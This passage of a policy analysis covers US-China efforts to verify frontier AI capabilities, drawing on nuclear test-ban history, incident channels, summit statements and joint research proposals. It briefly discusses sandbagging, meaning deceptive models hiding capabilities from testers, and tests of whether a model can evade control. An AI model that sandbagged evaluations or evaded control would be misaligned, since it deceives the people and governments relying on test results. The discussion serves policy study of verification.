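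Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to show how politicians use this kind of uncertainty. During the test-ban debates, scientists found that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. How well this would work depended on the geology, the construction and whether inspectors noticed other signs. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions most favorable to cheating and insisted that any remaining risk was unacceptable. Supporters emphasized how difficult this was and what would happen to a state that got caught.

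Sandbagging could easily play the same role in an argument about AI. The experiments with hidden sandbaggers would give opponents real evidence that testers can miss a deceptive model. Supporters could fairly reply that training on correct demonstrations usually overcomes sandbagging, and that a cheat would also have to deceive its own staff or keep them quiet.

Daley suggests testing such doubts before negotiators take fixed positions. The two sides would agree on what a cheater could do, disclose who paid for the research, have other teams repeat it and publish the range of uncertainty. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps starting with parallel national exercises.

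### Where the United States and China stand

The two governments have started with a proposal much less intrusive than any of the checks in the table. On September 20, 2026, in New York, Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, though Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen the issue. China's first response was noncommittal. Its trade negotiator called the talks "not bad", Stanciuc reports, while the official Chinese summary didn't address the proposal.

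Later that week, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House to set up an incident channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The governments have not publicly said who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what either side should do after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, EconoTimes, 2026).

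An alert would reveal only what a government chose to report, but even that could expose a model that nobody outside the developer knew about, like the OpenAI models behind the July attacks. A government might therefore hesitate to send one. Earlier crisis lines have also failed when they were needed. In 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

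The dialogue might do more for capability checks than the alert channel. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, recommends sharing them, particularly for tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade control. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) concludes that research on verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

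Sharing a testing method with a rival is a much smaller step than letting the rival use it on your models, but it could reduce disagreements over scores like those that arose even among friendly governments.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterward that they both wanted at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't include the phrase. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

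The clearest result concerns weapons. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He did not describe any way to verify compliance. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

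### Objections in Washington and Beijing

American officials object to anything that looks like international control. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it. A joint inspection body would be hard to reconcile with either statement, but a limited exchange of tests between two governments might be compatible with both.

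On September 8, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious campaigns to distill American models, which means training other models on their answers. Beijing called the accusation groundless, but American developers would still worry about what Chinese inspectors might do with a model's answers, even if the weights never left the test site.

Beijing complains that the rules favor American companies, and Lim and Kok report that China objects to measures that could prevent it from catching up. China therefore has some reason to prefer capability caps to chip counts, since a cap above its current level would leave it room to advance. A full chip inventory would also show how many restricted American chips had reached China. The US position favors chip-based measures. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its chip restrictions again, including on data centers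 abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

Some Chinese experts support verification. Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that governments shouldn't wait for trust before they cooperate. Dong proposes repeatable tests by third parties before a model's release, followed by tamper-evident records of how it is used. Scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere would decide together which capabilities to test and how to test them without exposing weights or trade secrets.

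Dong also argues that Beijing can't separate an evaluation system built around US companies' closed models from those companies' interests, while Washington gets little reassurance from a Chinese safety pledge that outsiders can't check. Dong accepts that choosing limits and test data would remain political under any system. Dong hopes cryptography can replace access, but this is probably premature because proofs for large models still take so long.

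Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that the alert system wouldn't require strategic trust, only an acknowledgment that both countries are vulnerable. Wagman (2026) makes a similar case from the American side in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, calling for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. But George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that substance will come only after the countries build trust.

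The most direct collaboration so far is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese, American and European researchers that the Safe AI Forum published on November 24. It discusses how to turn broad goals into checkable claims and describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspectors and jointly run tests would presumably belong to the first group, cryptographic proofs to the second, and network taps or chip tracking to the third. The paper doesn't claim that either government would accept these methods, and it calls for more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry.

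In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 28, leading figures from all the major AI developers also asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo connects this request to verification, which could let the United States and China slow down without having to trust each other. The letter is evidence that people in the industry want the option of slowing down, but it doesn't show that their companies would let a foreign inspector test an unreleased model.

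Even with political support, each government would have to decide who speaks for it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both the US and China, the people who know how to test models are not the ones with authority. CAISI has the most expertise in the US government, but it can't license models or block their release. China has no evaluator with clear authority. An earlier AI dialogue, held in Geneva in May 2024, didn't continue after the US administration changed, mainly because, according to Asia Society, it was staffed by generalist diplomats and White House officials.

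Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest place to begin technical exchanges, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants others to acquire these weapons. The US Energy Department's nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for such risks since April 2024, but in a Top Secret environment. The hacking benchmark that Trump ordered in June will also be classified. To test models jointly with China, Washington would have to develop other tests that it was willing to show Beijing.
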